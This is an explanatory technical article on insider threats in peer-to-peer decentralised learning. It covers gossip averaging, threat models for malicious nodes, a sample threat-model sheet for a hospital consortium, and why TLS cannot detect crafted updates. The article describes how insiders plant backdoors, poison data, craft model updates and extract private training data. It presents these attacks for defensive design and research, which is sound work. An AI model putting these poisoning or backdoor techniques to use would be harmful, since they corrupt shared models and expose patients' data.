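# Insider threats in peer-to-peer decentralised learning: what transport encryption protects and what it leaves to the training design

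## How peer-to-peer training works and where an update can be read

In peer-to-peer decentralised learning, several machines train one machine-learning model together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each machine trains its own copy of the model on its own data, sends the result directly to a few other machines, and averages what it receives with its own copy. Other names for the method include decentralised federated learning, gossip learning and (mostly in medicine) swarm learning.

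A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes a small change to each parameter that would lower the loss, applies those changes and repeats. Each repetition usually uses a fresh random sample of examples, in which case the method is called *stochastic* gradient descent (SGD).

### With a server and without one

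Federated learning, the better-known way to train a model together, relies on a central server. The server sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on local data and sends the changed model back, and the server averages the returned models into the next version. Participants never communicate with one another. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) point out in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* that the server can therefore read each contribution separately, while participants receive only the average.

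Without the server, the participants must do its work themselves. Each participant's machine is a *node*, and the nodes it exchanges data with directly are its *neighbours*. The *communication graph* is the map of which nodes are neighbours, and it might be a ring, a random network or a full mesh. A node's *update* is the parameters or gradients it sends after training. Every neighbour receives that individual update rather than an average of several nodes' updates. Instead of sharing a single current model, each node holds a slightly different version, and the versions become more alike over many rounds.

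One reason to train peer-to-peer is to avoid concentrating traffic at a server. A server with $n$ participants has to handle $n$ updates a round, whereas a peer-to-peer node handles only as many as it has neighbours, which is two on a ring of any length. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved that over a long enough run the peer-to-peer version needs about as much total computation as the server version. In their tests, on up to 112 graphics processors (GPUs), it ran up to ten times faster than the server version on a slow network and at about the same speed on a fast one.

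The other attraction is that nobody has to trust one central party. Sharma, Zhao and colleagues, in *How to Learn Collaboratively*, describe the federated server as a single point of failure whose honesty every client depends on. They also note that without a server, each participant has to compute and send more, and the copies of the model may never quite match. How much removing the server improves privacy is disputed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that it doesn't improve privacy at all, because neighbours can now read what only the server could read before.

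The design appears in two settings. In the first, a handful of institutions hold private data that they cannot or will not pool. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* (Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single clinical centre often has too little data, or data too uniform, to train a good model alone. These groups can be very small. In *SwarmMAP*, a project on classifying cells from genetic sequencing, three peers represented three institutions. They kept their data local and averaged their models at fixed intervals, weighting each model by the size of its dataset.

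In large-model training over the internet, hardware is scarce, but the data are often public. Bandwidth is the main constraint on how the training is designed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that exchanging a full update after every training step over home connections would stretch the training of a 671-billion-parameter model to 5,000 years. Nodes therefore take many local steps between exchanges and compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter language model this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), with 30 local steps per exchange and no list of approved participants. About 20 peers took part, each with eight data-centre GPUs, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Pluralis instead used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a 7.5-billion-parameter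 model. Training runs are still getting larger, and Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes one at the hundred-billion-parameter scale.

### One round of D-PSGD

The standard algorithm is decentralised parallel SGD, or D-PSGD, in the form that Lian and colleagues analysed. All nodes start from the same parameters and work in lockstep. In each round, every node does three things:

1. It takes a local step: it draws a random sample from its own data, computes the gradient and adjusts its parameters.
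2. It sends the adjusted parameters to each neighbour and receives theirs.
3. It replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and the ones it has just received.

In symbols, for node $i$:

$$u_i = x_i - \gamma\, g_i, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, u_j$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the node's parameters at the start of the round, $g_i$ for its gradient, $\gamma$ for the size of the step and $u_i$ for the update it sends. The number $W_{ij}$ is a *mixing weight*, the share of node $j$'s update in node $i$'s new model. It is zero where no link joins the two nodes. Each node's weights, including the weight $W_{ii}$ it gives itself, add up to 1, so the result is a true average and does not grow or shrink from round to round. (Lian and colleagues write the averaging before the local step, and remark that the two can trade places without harm to their proofs. The order here is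 the one Pasquini and colleagues use.)

Researchers call the averaging step in peer-to-peer training *gossip averaging* because a value spreads from neighbour to neighbour like a rumour. The method is much older than its use in machine learning. One of the earliest references is a 1984 thesis by Tsitsiklis, according to *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026).

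More links between nodes spread the values faster but require more traffic. Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification*, divided 277,524 images of breast tissue by patient, spread the training part over six nodes and tried three graphs. A ring needed 12 model transmissions per round, a random graph with three neighbours per node needed 18, and a full mesh needed 30. Models trained on the denser graphs classified better. In the main experiment, the full mesh reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.880 for training with a central server.

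### What the mixing weights do

Suppose three nodes are connected in a line, A–B–C, so that B has two neighbours and A and C have one each. For simplicity, the model has a single parameter. After the local step, A holds 3, B holds 12 and C holds 6.

The obvious choice is for each node to weight everything it has equally. A and C then average two numbers with weights of 1/2, and B averages three with weights of 1/3. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, use a different rule, which depends on how many neighbours each end of a link has:

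$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\max(d_i, d_j)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of node $i$'s neighbours, and each node gives the remaining weight to its own value. In the three-node line, every link has weight 1/3, so A and C give their own values a weight of 2/3 and B gives its own 1/3.

| Node | After the local step | After averaging, equal weights | After averaging, neighbour-count rule |
|---|---|---|---|
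| A | 3 | ½·3 + ½·12 = 7.5 | ⅔·3 + ⅓·12 = 6 |
| B | 12 | ⅓·3 + ⅓·12 + ⅓·6 = 7 | ⅓·3 + ⅓·12 + ⅓·6 = 7 |
| C | 6 | ½·12 + ½·6 = 9 | ⅓·12 + ⅔·6 = 8 |
| Mean of the three | 7 | 7.83 | 7 |

Equal weights have moved the mean because B's 12 entered all three averages and had half the weight in two of them. If the nodes kept averaging without further training, they would settle on 7.71 instead of 7. In *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that, under equal weighting, a node's long-run influence is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. In the line, B's share is therefore 3/7 and the other two nodes have 2/7 each.

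The neighbour-count rule avoids this by making the weights that all nodes give to any one node also add up to 1 (the matrix $W$ is then *doubly stochastic*). Each node then has a third of the influence. Lian and colleagues assume weights of this kind. Sharma and colleagues observe that training converges in practice without them, so a real system may well use plain equal weights, which give its best-connected nodes more influence than the rest.

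Distance also matters, because a node receives its neighbours' updates whole but gets those of other nodes only in diluted form. A has no link to C, so after one round A's value contains nothing of C's. After two rounds under equal weights, it contains a sixth of C's original 6, which arrived through B already mixed with other values. Pasquini and colleagues do the same calculation for a line of five nodes and find that an update from one end reaches the other at 1/54 of its strength.

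### The path of an update from memory to memory

B sends its 12 to A over a link with transport encryption, which protects data between two machines until the receiver decrypts it.

| Stage | Form of the update | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's memory after the local step | Plain numbers | B | B |
| Serialisation and compression at B | Plain bytes | B | B |
| Encryption at B | Bytes turning into ciphertext | B | B, until the encryption is complete |
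| Network, including any relay | Ciphertext | Nobody on the way | Nobody without A noticing, though a carrier can delay or drop it |
| Decryption at A | Plain bytes | A | A |
| Averaging at A | Plain numbers | A | A |

"B" here means whoever controls the software on B's machine. That person can read the 12 and replace it with another number before the machine sends anything. Libraries for this kind of training make such changes easy because a program may need to rescale or clean up its parameters first. The hivemind library, which averages parameters between peers, gives the local program its tensors (the arrays of parameters) on request, and the usage example in its documentation adds 1 to the first tensor before averaging starts. The program can also set the weight its own node carries in the average.

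Serialisation turns the number into bytes. As a 32-bit floating-point value, 12 becomes 41 40 00 00 in hexadecimal. Large runs also compress heavily at this point. In Lidin and colleagues' run, each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value plus its position, which made the message more than 146 times smaller. The result may look like noise, but anyone who knows the format can decode it.

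The next step is encryption, if someone has added it. According to its *SECURITY.md*, the widely used machine-learning framework PyTorch has distributed-training functions that send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere, and its developers intend them for internal networks only. A designer who uses them across the internet has to add TLS (the protocol that also protects web traffic) or something similar. Psyche, the training network in Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, uses the networking library iroh for encryption. iroh identifies each node by a public key, and each end checks the other's key as the connection opens.

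On the network, the update may pass through a relay, a machine that forwards traffic for nodes behind firewalls. The relay has no key, so its operator can learn which devices are exchanging data, when and how much, but not the contents, according to iroh's *Security & Privacy*. *Circuit Relay*, from libp2p, another peer-to-peer networking library, likewise says that a relay can neither read nor tamper with the connections it forwards.

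Transport encryption stops protecting B's number at A, because A has to compute with it. A must multiply the number by a mixing weight and add the product to its own share, ½·3 + ½·12, which it cannot do on the ciphertext that TLS or iroh delivers. A's software therefore decrypts and unpacks the bytes, and holds B's individual value, 12, before averaging it. (Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of several updates, can avoid this, but it has to be added to the training design because the encrypted link does not provide it.) A can also store the number, or combine it by a rule other than the plain average, such as robust aggregation, which limits the effect of a minority of bad updates.

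Some systems route updates differently, which changes who can read them. In the hospital network of *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis*, a program on a blockchain appoints one member at a time to do the averaging, which temporarily puts that member in the position of a federated server. In the system of Lidin and colleagues, peers have no direct links. Each uploads its update to a cloud storage folder whose location every participant can see, a validator picks the updates to use, and all the peers download those. Every peer can therefore read the chosen updates of every other, as if the communication graph were a full mesh. The storage company also holds a readable copy unless the peers encrypt the file itself, because the encrypted connection ends at the company's servers.

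## Describing the attacker who is a legitimate participant

A threat model is a written statement of who the attacker is, what they can and cannot do, and what counts as harm. Nobody can judge a design without one, because every design fails against a strong enough attacker.

An *insider* controls a node with valid credentials, while an *outsider* controls the network between nodes but has neither a node nor valid credentials. Transport encryption protects against the outsider, and the Internet threat model in RFC 3552 assumes that neither end machine has been compromised. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) assumes TLS on every link and authenticated keys throughout, but still has to account for an attacker who controls just under a quarter of the nodes and sends *crafted updates*, which the attacker chooses for their effect instead of computing them by honest training.

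Papers do not use these words consistently. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) uses "insider" only for genuine members who cheat, and calls someone who has taken over members' machines an external attacker. Both kinds of attacker hold valid credentials, so both are insiders in the sense above.

### How a valid node turns hostile

The most direct way for an attacker to become a participant is to join in bad faith. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) warns that any malicious party can enter the network and tamper with training unless the designers control access. Vetting newcomers does not help against a member whose aims change later, perhaps because someone buys the company that runs the node or bribes an administrator. Such a node has a clean record until then. *Hopper* (2026), which concerns how nodes in large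 networks find one another, includes this case in its tests, with hostile nodes that follow the rules for 10,000 rounds and then attack.

The other two routes don't require a dishonest member. Malware can take over an honest member's machine, which may be easier than breaking into a well-guarded federated server, according to *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023). Or a thief can steal a node's private key and connect from somewhere else. *Decentralized Federated Learning* (Hallaji, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2024) lists this attack for systems built on a blockchain. The thief doesn't have the victim's machine or training data, but the other nodes accept the thief's updates as the victim's and send their own in return.

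It also matters when the attacker picks its nodes. Touat and colleagues assume a *static* attacker, who picks them before the protocol starts and cannot change them later. This covers a participant who behaves honestly at first and misbehaves later, but not malware that spreads during the run to whichever node has just become useful. To cover such malware, a designer needs to assume an *adaptive* attacker like the one in *Secret Quorums* (2024), who can take over any node at any moment, based on what it has observed so far, up to a fixed total.

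### What an insider can do, and where its power stops

1. It reads every update that its neighbours send it.
2. It knows the model, its own data and the *aggregation rule*, the formula by which a node combines received updates with its own. As Jia and colleagues point out, it knows the rule because it is part of the system.
3. It can send any numbers it likes, provided that they have the right format. It can also send different numbers to different neighbours (equivocation).
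4. It can wait. A *rushing* attacker sends last, after seeing the other updates of the round, and so can work out exactly which numbers will move an average to where it wants. Fixing the order of sending does not remove this power: Pasquini and colleagues got comparable results with updates from the round before.
5. It can collude. In El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, the hostile nodes know one another and therefore know who is honest. No honest node has that information.
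6. It may be able to choose its neighbours. Many peer-to-peer protocols leave that choice to the participants, so an attacker can simply connect to its victim. A protocol that picks neighbours at random is not immune either. In one of the protocols that *Hopper* examines, hostile nodes made up 20% of the network but about 68% of the entries in honest nodes' lists of peers once they attacked.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) assume that the attacker cannot directly change an honest node's state or tamper with messages between two honest nodes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call their attacker "omniscient but not omnipotent". It can delay messages, but not all of them indefinitely, and it cannot forge where a message came from.

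The attacker is not allowed to change an honest node's state directly, but it can still steer the training, because each honest node starts its local step from an average that includes the attacker's values. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) observes that under plain averaging the attacker can drive the honest nodes' parameters to zero or make them grow without limit.

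The limits on what the attacker can read and forge hold only if the links use authenticated encryption. *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization* (2024) leaves most links unencrypted to avoid the overhead of encrypting every message, so its threat model has to assume that colluding nodes can read everything sent over those links as well as the messages they receive.

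Many published attackers know far more than a real insider could. The attacker in He and colleagues' work knows every honest node's data and model, and the one in *VALID* (2024) knows the whole graph and every message so far. Researchers usually assume this much knowledge out of caution, because a defence that survives such an attacker doesn't depend on secrecy. This reasoning works for attacks on the model but makes no sense for attacks on privacy, because an attacker who already has everyone's data has nothing left to extract. A threat model that covers both kinds of attack therefore needs to specify what the attacker knows separately for each.

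### Reading, interfering and the reasons for either

A *passive* insider follows the protocol and studies what it receives, while an *active* one forges updates. The passive insider sends exactly what an honest node would send, so inspecting its updates cannot expose it. It may also become active later. Hallaji and colleagues describe an attacker who first learns the model by reading what it receives and then uses that knowledge to forge updates.

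Both passive and active insiders may try to extract private data. *Membership inference* tests whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a node's training data. *Gradient inversion* reconstructs training examples from an update. An active insider can also make a neighbour's next update reveal more by sending it parameters chosen for that purpose.

Other attackers want to reduce the model's accuracy. Sending random numbers as updates might do this, but somebody would notice. A small loss is harder to detect and may be all that a competitor needs. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that could have reached 85% accuracy but reaches 78–82%. Its owners have no benchmark to compare it with, so they assume this is the best possible result.

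A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern on a picture of a traffic sign. Researchers measure it by the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Syros and colleagues point out that the attacker's two aims conflict, since a stronger backdoor is likely to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and so reveal the attack.

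An insider may also want a better model than its partners get. In Jia and colleagues' scenario, several banks train a fraud detector together and some of them cheat. The cheats need to learn from the honest banks, so they can't just send them rubbish and ignore their updates. Instead, they choose updates that keep each victim's averaged model close to its model from before averaging, so that the victim goes on producing useful updates, while pushing the averaged model away from what the honest members' average would have been. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 30% of the participants cheating, the cheats' models ended up at least 11% more accurate than the others.

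Finally, a *free-rider* does no training and sends a plausible update to collect the shared model or a payment. It need not intend any harm.

### Poisoned data and altered updates

An attacker can corrupt a node's contribution at two points. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the training examples or their labels, and the software computes an update from them as usual. In *model poisoning*, the attacker crafts the update directly.

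A participant who controls their training software is more powerful than one who can only poison the training data. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) made this point early on, and Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate it with the gradient of max(*x*, *y*) with respect to *x*. This gradient is always 0 or 1, so unmodified software will never report 5, whatever data it is given, but an attacker who controls the software can report 5 directly. In their tests of server-based training on handwritten characters, poisoned data at 0.1% of the participants cut accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while crafted updates from 0.01% of participants cut it to 73.4%.

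But data poisoning is easier. As *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes, it takes only some influence over how a participant collects data. At a hospital, a clerk who can enter false records might do this without using the training machine. A threat model should therefore list the two attacks separately, because different people can carry them out.

### How published threat models differ

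A *Byzantine node* is one that may deviate from the protocol in any way, by fault or by intent. Most papers limit how many there are, but they count them differently. *Resilient Self/Event-Triggered Consensus Based on Ternary Control* (2020) defines the two common limits. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of bad nodes and $\mathcal{N}_i$ the neighbours of node $i$, then

$$|\mathcal{A}| \le F \quad (F\text{-total}), \qquad |\mathcal{N}_i \cap \mathcal{A}| \le F \ \text{ for every honest } i \quad (F\text{-local}).$$

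On a ring of 12 nodes with $F = 1$ in the local limit, two Byzantine nodes at positions 1 and 3 break the limit, because both neighbours of node 2 are Byzantine. But six Byzantine nodes can satisfy it if they sit in pairs with two honest nodes between one pair and the next.

Those six would still wreck the training, since they cut the honest nodes into three isolated pairs. He and colleagues therefore require the honest nodes to stay connected when all the Byzantine nodes are removed. On a ring, any two non-adjacent Byzantine nodes violate this requirement. *FedSharp* (2026) uses a ring and places the Byzantine nodes at random, which suits accidental faults better than an attacker who can choose which nodes to compromise.

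He and colleagues also replace the number of Byzantine nodes with the total mixing weight that an honest node gives its Byzantine neighbours. They consider the overall fraction of Byzantine nodes irrelevant, because one with heavily weighted links to every other node can have more influence than many with lightly weighted links. The two measures agree only in a full mesh with equal weights.

Changing links complicate the count further. In El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, every honest node fetches updates from a fresh random set of peers each round, so the number of Byzantine ones it meets is a matter of chance. Suppose that two of 12 nodes are Byzantine and each honest node fetches from three of the other 11. The chance that a given node draws both in one round is

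$$\frac{\binom{2}{2}\binom{9}{1}}{\binom{11}{3}} = \frac{9}{165} \approx 5.5\%.$$

When that happens, two of the four models the node combines (counting its own) are Byzantine, so a rule that relies on an honest majority no longer has one. The node has a 99.6% chance of facing this at least once in 100 rounds. El Mrini and colleagues therefore set their limit to hold, with high probability, for all honest nodes in all rounds at once, and choose the number of peers to fetch from accordingly.

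Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) criticise most evaluations in *BackDFL* for using simplified threat models in which attackers do not adapt to the defence. Their own attacker adapts but doesn't know the network graph. In their tests, existing defences failed when 15% of the nodes were malicious. The table applies each paper's figure to a network of 12 nodes.

| Work | Byzantine nodes | Out of 12 | What the attacker knows | Links |
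|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 6*f* + 1 for a lighter method | 3, or 1 | Everything, including the data | All to all |
| Jia and colleagues | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 | 3 | The aggregation rule and all updates | Mainly all to all |
| Touat and colleagues | Fewer than a quarter | 2 | What its nodes receive | Fixed tree of small committees |
| El Mrini and colleagues | Fewer than half | 5 | Everything, including each round's random choices | New every round |
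| He and colleagues | Limit on weight per neighbourhood | Depends on the graph | Everything | Fixed |
| Bouchiha and colleagues | 15% in the main tests | 1.8 | Its neighbours' updates, but not the graph | Fixed |
| Syros and colleagues | 5% is enough for a backdoor | 0.6 | Updates sent to its nodes; all or 20% of the graph | Fixed, with failures in some tests |

### A threat-model sheet for 12 hospitals

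Whether hospitals need to worry about crafted updates is disputed. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect in groups of up to a hundred organisations, even under plain averaging. They also consider crafted updates an unlikely threat in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. However, they studied only training with a server and only attacks on overall accuracy. A contract may deter a hospital from cheating, but it does not stop a thief with a stolen key, and a passive reader leaves little evidence of a breach.

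The same authors object that papers assume absurdly many attackers. If a quarter of the users of Google's Gboard keyboard were attackers, that would mean 250 million phones. In a consortium of 12 hospitals, a quarter is only three, and an attacker could get into several hospitals through one supplier with remote access to them. The sheet below allows for two attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' lighter method would then need 13 nodes, which is one more than the consortium has, but their other method needs only seven.

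The hospitals in this example use a full mesh with equal weights, so two hostile members together control a sixth of the weight in every average. An insider cannot read the link between two honest hospitals, but this limit does not protect privacy in a full mesh because each hospital sends the insider the same update it sends the other. The pass marks are examples, and a real consortium would set its own.

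| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | 12 hospitals train one diagnostic model. Each exchanges updates with the other 11 every round, over fixed links with authenticated encryption. |
| What needs protection | Patient records, the model's accuracy at every hospital, and its behaviour on unusual inputs |
| Ways in | Malware, a stolen key, or a member whose aims change. Joining in bad faith is less likely, because the members know one another. |
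| Hostile nodes | Any two, colluding. The attacker may take over either in mid-run, and the honest ten do not know which two they are. |
| Reads | Every update from the ten honest hospitals, separately, in every round |
| Knows | The model, the aggregation rule, the graph and its own two hospitals' data. Tests of accuracy and backdoors also give it the honest hospitals' data; tests of privacy do not. |
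| Sends | Any numbers in the right format, different ones to different hospitals, and last in the round |
| Chooses neighbours | No need, as the mesh links it to everyone |
| Cannot | Alter traffic between honest hospitals, use their keys, change their software or data, or break the encryption |
| Passive insider | Follows the protocol, keeps every update and searches them for patient data. No alarm will reveal it. |
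| Active insider | Crafts updates to plant a backdoor, lower accuracy, gain an advantage over the other hospitals or draw out more patient data |
| Free-rider | Sends plausible updates without training, to get the model |
| Data poisoning | Also possible for a member of staff who can enter false records but has no access to the training machine |
| Outside the model | Three or more hostile hospitals at once |
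| The design passes if | With any two hospitals hostile, accuracy at each honest one stays within 2 percentage points of a clean run, the attack success rate stays within 5 points of a clean run, and membership inference does hardly better than guessing. A hospital that skips training is found out within 20 rounds. |

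## Choosing transport encryption and stating what it covers

In the hospitals' threat model, an attacker cannot alter traffic between two honest hospitals. Transport encryption makes this assumption reasonable. To configure it properly, a designer needs to know which properties it provides and which assumptions about the machines at each end it depends on.

### Three properties and an assumption

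The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the Internet's technical standards and publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, better known as RFC 3552, divide communication security into three properties:

- *Confidentiality* keeps data secret from unintended listeners.
- *Data integrity* means that the data the receiver gets are the same data that the sender sent.
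- *Peer entity authentication* means that the party at the other end is the intended one.

Confidentiality and integrity are worth little without authentication. If A sets up a perfectly encrypted link with an attacker posing as B, the attacker still receives A's secrets. Authentication can also be one-way. On a telephone without caller ID, the caller knows which number they dialled, but the person who answers doesn't know who is calling.

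Rescorla and Korver assume that the attacker controls almost everything between the two machines and can read, remove, change or forge any packet. But they assume that the end systems "have not themselves been compromised", because defending against a compromised end system is "extraordinarily difficult". They add that a protocol can still limit the damage from such a compromise.

RFC 3552 has a separate category, *inappropriate usage*, for an authorised user who does something forbidden, such as a person who may send e-mail but attaches files above the permitted size. It treats this as a matter of systems security, not communication security. Crafted updates from a valid node fit this description well, so RFC 3552 gives no reason to expect an encrypted link to stop them.

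### Attempts to update the assumption

Arkko (2019) argued in *Changes in the Internet Threat Model* that a threat model limited to communications was "becoming outdated". Encryption had become so common that attackers were moving to easier targets, such as the end machines and the companies that run them. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) advised designers to treat the other parties to a protocol with suspicion even when communications are encrypted. They extended this advice to closed networks under a single manager, where some nodes may still be compromised.

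Arkko and Farrell (2020) proposed new wording for RFC 3552 in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*. RFC 3552 assumes that the end systems are sound. Arkko and Farrell assume this only of the end system that runs the protocol, and they ask designers to limit the damage when the other parties "become compromised" or act against that system's interests. They also proposed a short section on attacks in which the other end misuses what it has received.

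The threat model in RFC 3552 has not changed since 2003. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction, set up a programme to prepare an update but closed it in September 2022, with a notice that work would "continue by other means", which it did not specify (IAB, 2022). The proposed additions have expired at the IETF, as has a later attempt, *Internet Threat Model* (McFadden and Reid, 2022). However, Rescorla wrote in a 2020 IETF mailing-list discussion, *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, that the RFC recorded an existing consensus and did not set out to define a threat model. A designer who cites it as permission to ignore compromised peers is therefore reading too much into it.

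Arkko and Farrell's wording suits peer-to-peer training better because each hospital can reasonably design for the case in which its own machine is trustworthy but one of the other 11 is not.

### How a TLS 1.3 connection works

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, RFC 9846, July 2026) clarifies and tightens the 2018 specification without changing the version number. If node B opens a connection to node A to send an update, B is the *client* and A is the *server*, although these names describe only which node started the connection.

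1. **Key exchange.** B sends a random value, a list of the ciphers it supports and a *key share*. A chooses a cipher and replies with its own key share. From the two shares, both nodes compute the same secret, and they encrypt everything after this point.
2. **Parameters.** A sends its remaining settings. If it wants B to identify itself, it includes a certificate request.
3. **A's identity.** A sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the whole handshake so far with the matching private key. It finishes with a code, computed from the shared secret, that lets B confirm that both nodes saw the same handshake.
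4. **B's identity.** If A asked for a certificate, B now sends its own, with its own signature. B also sends a finishing code.
5. **Protected records.** The nodes derive fresh keys for the data and cut the data into records. The sender encrypts each record and adds a tag that the receiver checks. Each record's position in the sequence also enters the encryption, so the receiver rejects a record that someone has altered, repeated or moved.

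The key exchange usually relies on the Diffie–Hellman method, which is easiest to follow with tiny numbers. Both nodes know the public numbers 5 and 23. B picks the secret 7 and sends the remainder of $5^7$ divided by 23, which is 17. A picks the secret 3 and sends the remainder of $5^3$, which is 10. Then

$$10^7 \bmod 23 = 14 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 17^3 \bmod 23 = 14,$$

so both hold 14, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper sees 17 and 10 and would have to recover one of the secrets. With 23 that takes seconds, but at the sizes that TLS uses no existing computer can do it. An attacker in the middle could try to swap in its own key shares, but A's signature covers the handshake that A saw, so B would notice that it did not match.

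In TLS the server always proves its identity, but the client does so only if asked. This suits a website, which accepts visits from strangers, but not peer-to-peer training, where either node may open the connection. In *mutual TLS*, both nodes must present certificates. *Communication Encryption with Mutual TLS*, from the documentation of the peer-to-peer federated learning library P2PFL, says this is necessary because a one-sided check would leave the network open to impersonators and unauthorised participants.

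TLS leaves several decisions to the designer. As Rescorla explains, the standard does not define what an application should conclude from a certificate, so each hospital's software has to check the certificate's key against a list of the 12 members' keys. TLS also allows a server to send data before the client has proved its identity, so a node that answers a connection should hold back its update until it has verified the client.

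The designer should also leave 0-RTT mode off. This mode lets a returning client send data in its first message, which saves one network round trip, but an attacker can record that message and send it again. An update can take seconds or minutes to transmit, so the time saved is hardly worth the risk of counting the same update twice.

According to Rescorla, someone who steals a connection's current traffic secret from a machine's memory can compute every later traffic secret on that connection, even if the nodes regularly refresh their keys within it. Only a new handshake with a fresh key exchange ends the thief's access, so a training run that lasts for weeks should reconnect from time to time.

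New protocols that use TLS must require version 1.3, according to *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026, RFC 9852). They may still offer TLS 1.2 as a fallback where old equipment needs it, but never as the default. Salz and Aviram acknowledge that a careful administrator can configure TLS 1.2 securely, but TLS 1.3 needs much less care. The rule does not cover DTLS, the variant for connections that may lose packets or deliver them out of order.

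### The options in peer-to-peer libraries

Few teams write their own transport encryption. In libp2p, a node can secure an ordinary TCP connection with either TLS 1.3 or Noise, as libp2p's *TLS* explains. Noise is a framework for building handshakes from Diffie–Hellman exchanges and does not need certificates. The choice may depend on the programming language, since TLS is ready for production in the Go and JavaScript versions of libp2p but still experimental in the Python one, according to py-libp2p's *TLS Support Documentation*. Either handshake gives a node an encrypted link to the holder of a known key.

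Hivemind, the library for averaging parameters between peers, is less clear about encryption. Its documentation page on connecting nodes over the Internet does not mention it. learning-at-home's *libp2p Daemon* handles all of Hivemind's networking, and the addresses in Hivemind's examples use either TCP or QUIC, a newer protocol. QUIC requires TLS 1.3, as Salz and Aviram note, whereas TCP has no security of its own and depends on the handshake that libp2p adds. Connections over either protocol are therefore probably encrypted, but a reviewer should confirm this by checking the program's settings or capturing some traffic.

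The same documentation shows that an authenticated link may mean little in an open network. A new peer needs only the address of an existing peer to join. Its key then proves that it is the same peer each time it connects, but nobody has established who the peer is or whether to trust it. libp2p's *Security Considerations* warns developers that encrypted, authenticated channels still leave them "other important security issues" to solve, many of which have no perfect solution.

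### Why a crafted update passes every check

Any encryption scheme has to return the message that the sender put in. If $E_k$ stands for encryption with key $k$ and $D_k$ for decryption, then

$$D_k(E_k(m)) = m \quad \text{for every message } m.$$

"Every message" includes crafted updates. The rest of the argument follows in four steps:

1. Integrity means that the bytes A receives are the bytes B sent.
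2. Authentication means that whoever sent them held B's key.
3. B's update is honest only if $u_B = x_B - \gamma\, g_B$, where B really computed the gradient $g_B$ from its own data. To check this, A would need B's starting parameters, its data and the random sample it drew. The handshake and the records contain none of these.
4. A's checks on the connection therefore give the same result for an honest update and a crafted one.

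In the line of three nodes, B's honest value was 12, which travels as the bytes 41 40 00 00. Suppose B sends 120 instead, which travels as 42 F0 00 00. B's software encrypts those four bytes and adds a valid tag. A checks the tag, decrypts the bytes and correctly concludes that B sent 120 and that nobody altered it on the way. With equal weights, A's new value is ½·3 + ½·120 = 61.5 instead of 7.5.

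A could reject 120 as implausible, using a rule in the training software based on what updates normally look like. A could apply that rule equally well to an update that arrived on a memory stick.

### Would stronger encryption help?

Longer keys make it harder for an attacker to break the cipher by guessing. An insider does not need to guess, because it has its own valid key and its neighbours set up connections with it.

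Post-quantum cryptography protects against outsiders who record hospital traffic today and decrypt it years later, when the patients may still be alive. A large quantum computer could make this possible by recovering the secrets in a Diffie–Hellman exchange. RFC 9846 allows newer kinds of key exchange, and the IETF is standardising post-quantum methods only for TLS 1.3 and later. Hospitals have good reason to adopt these methods. They don't protect against insiders, though, because a post-quantum connection must still deliver B's 120 to A intact.

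Rotating keys helps against a thief. Arkko and Farrell note a trend towards short-lived certificates, which leave less time to misuse a stolen key. If a hospital replaces its key each week and the thief has no lasting access to its machine, the thief is locked out within a week. But rotation doesn't stop a dishonest member, who receives the new key along with everyone else, or malware on an honest member's machine, which can use each new key as it arrives.

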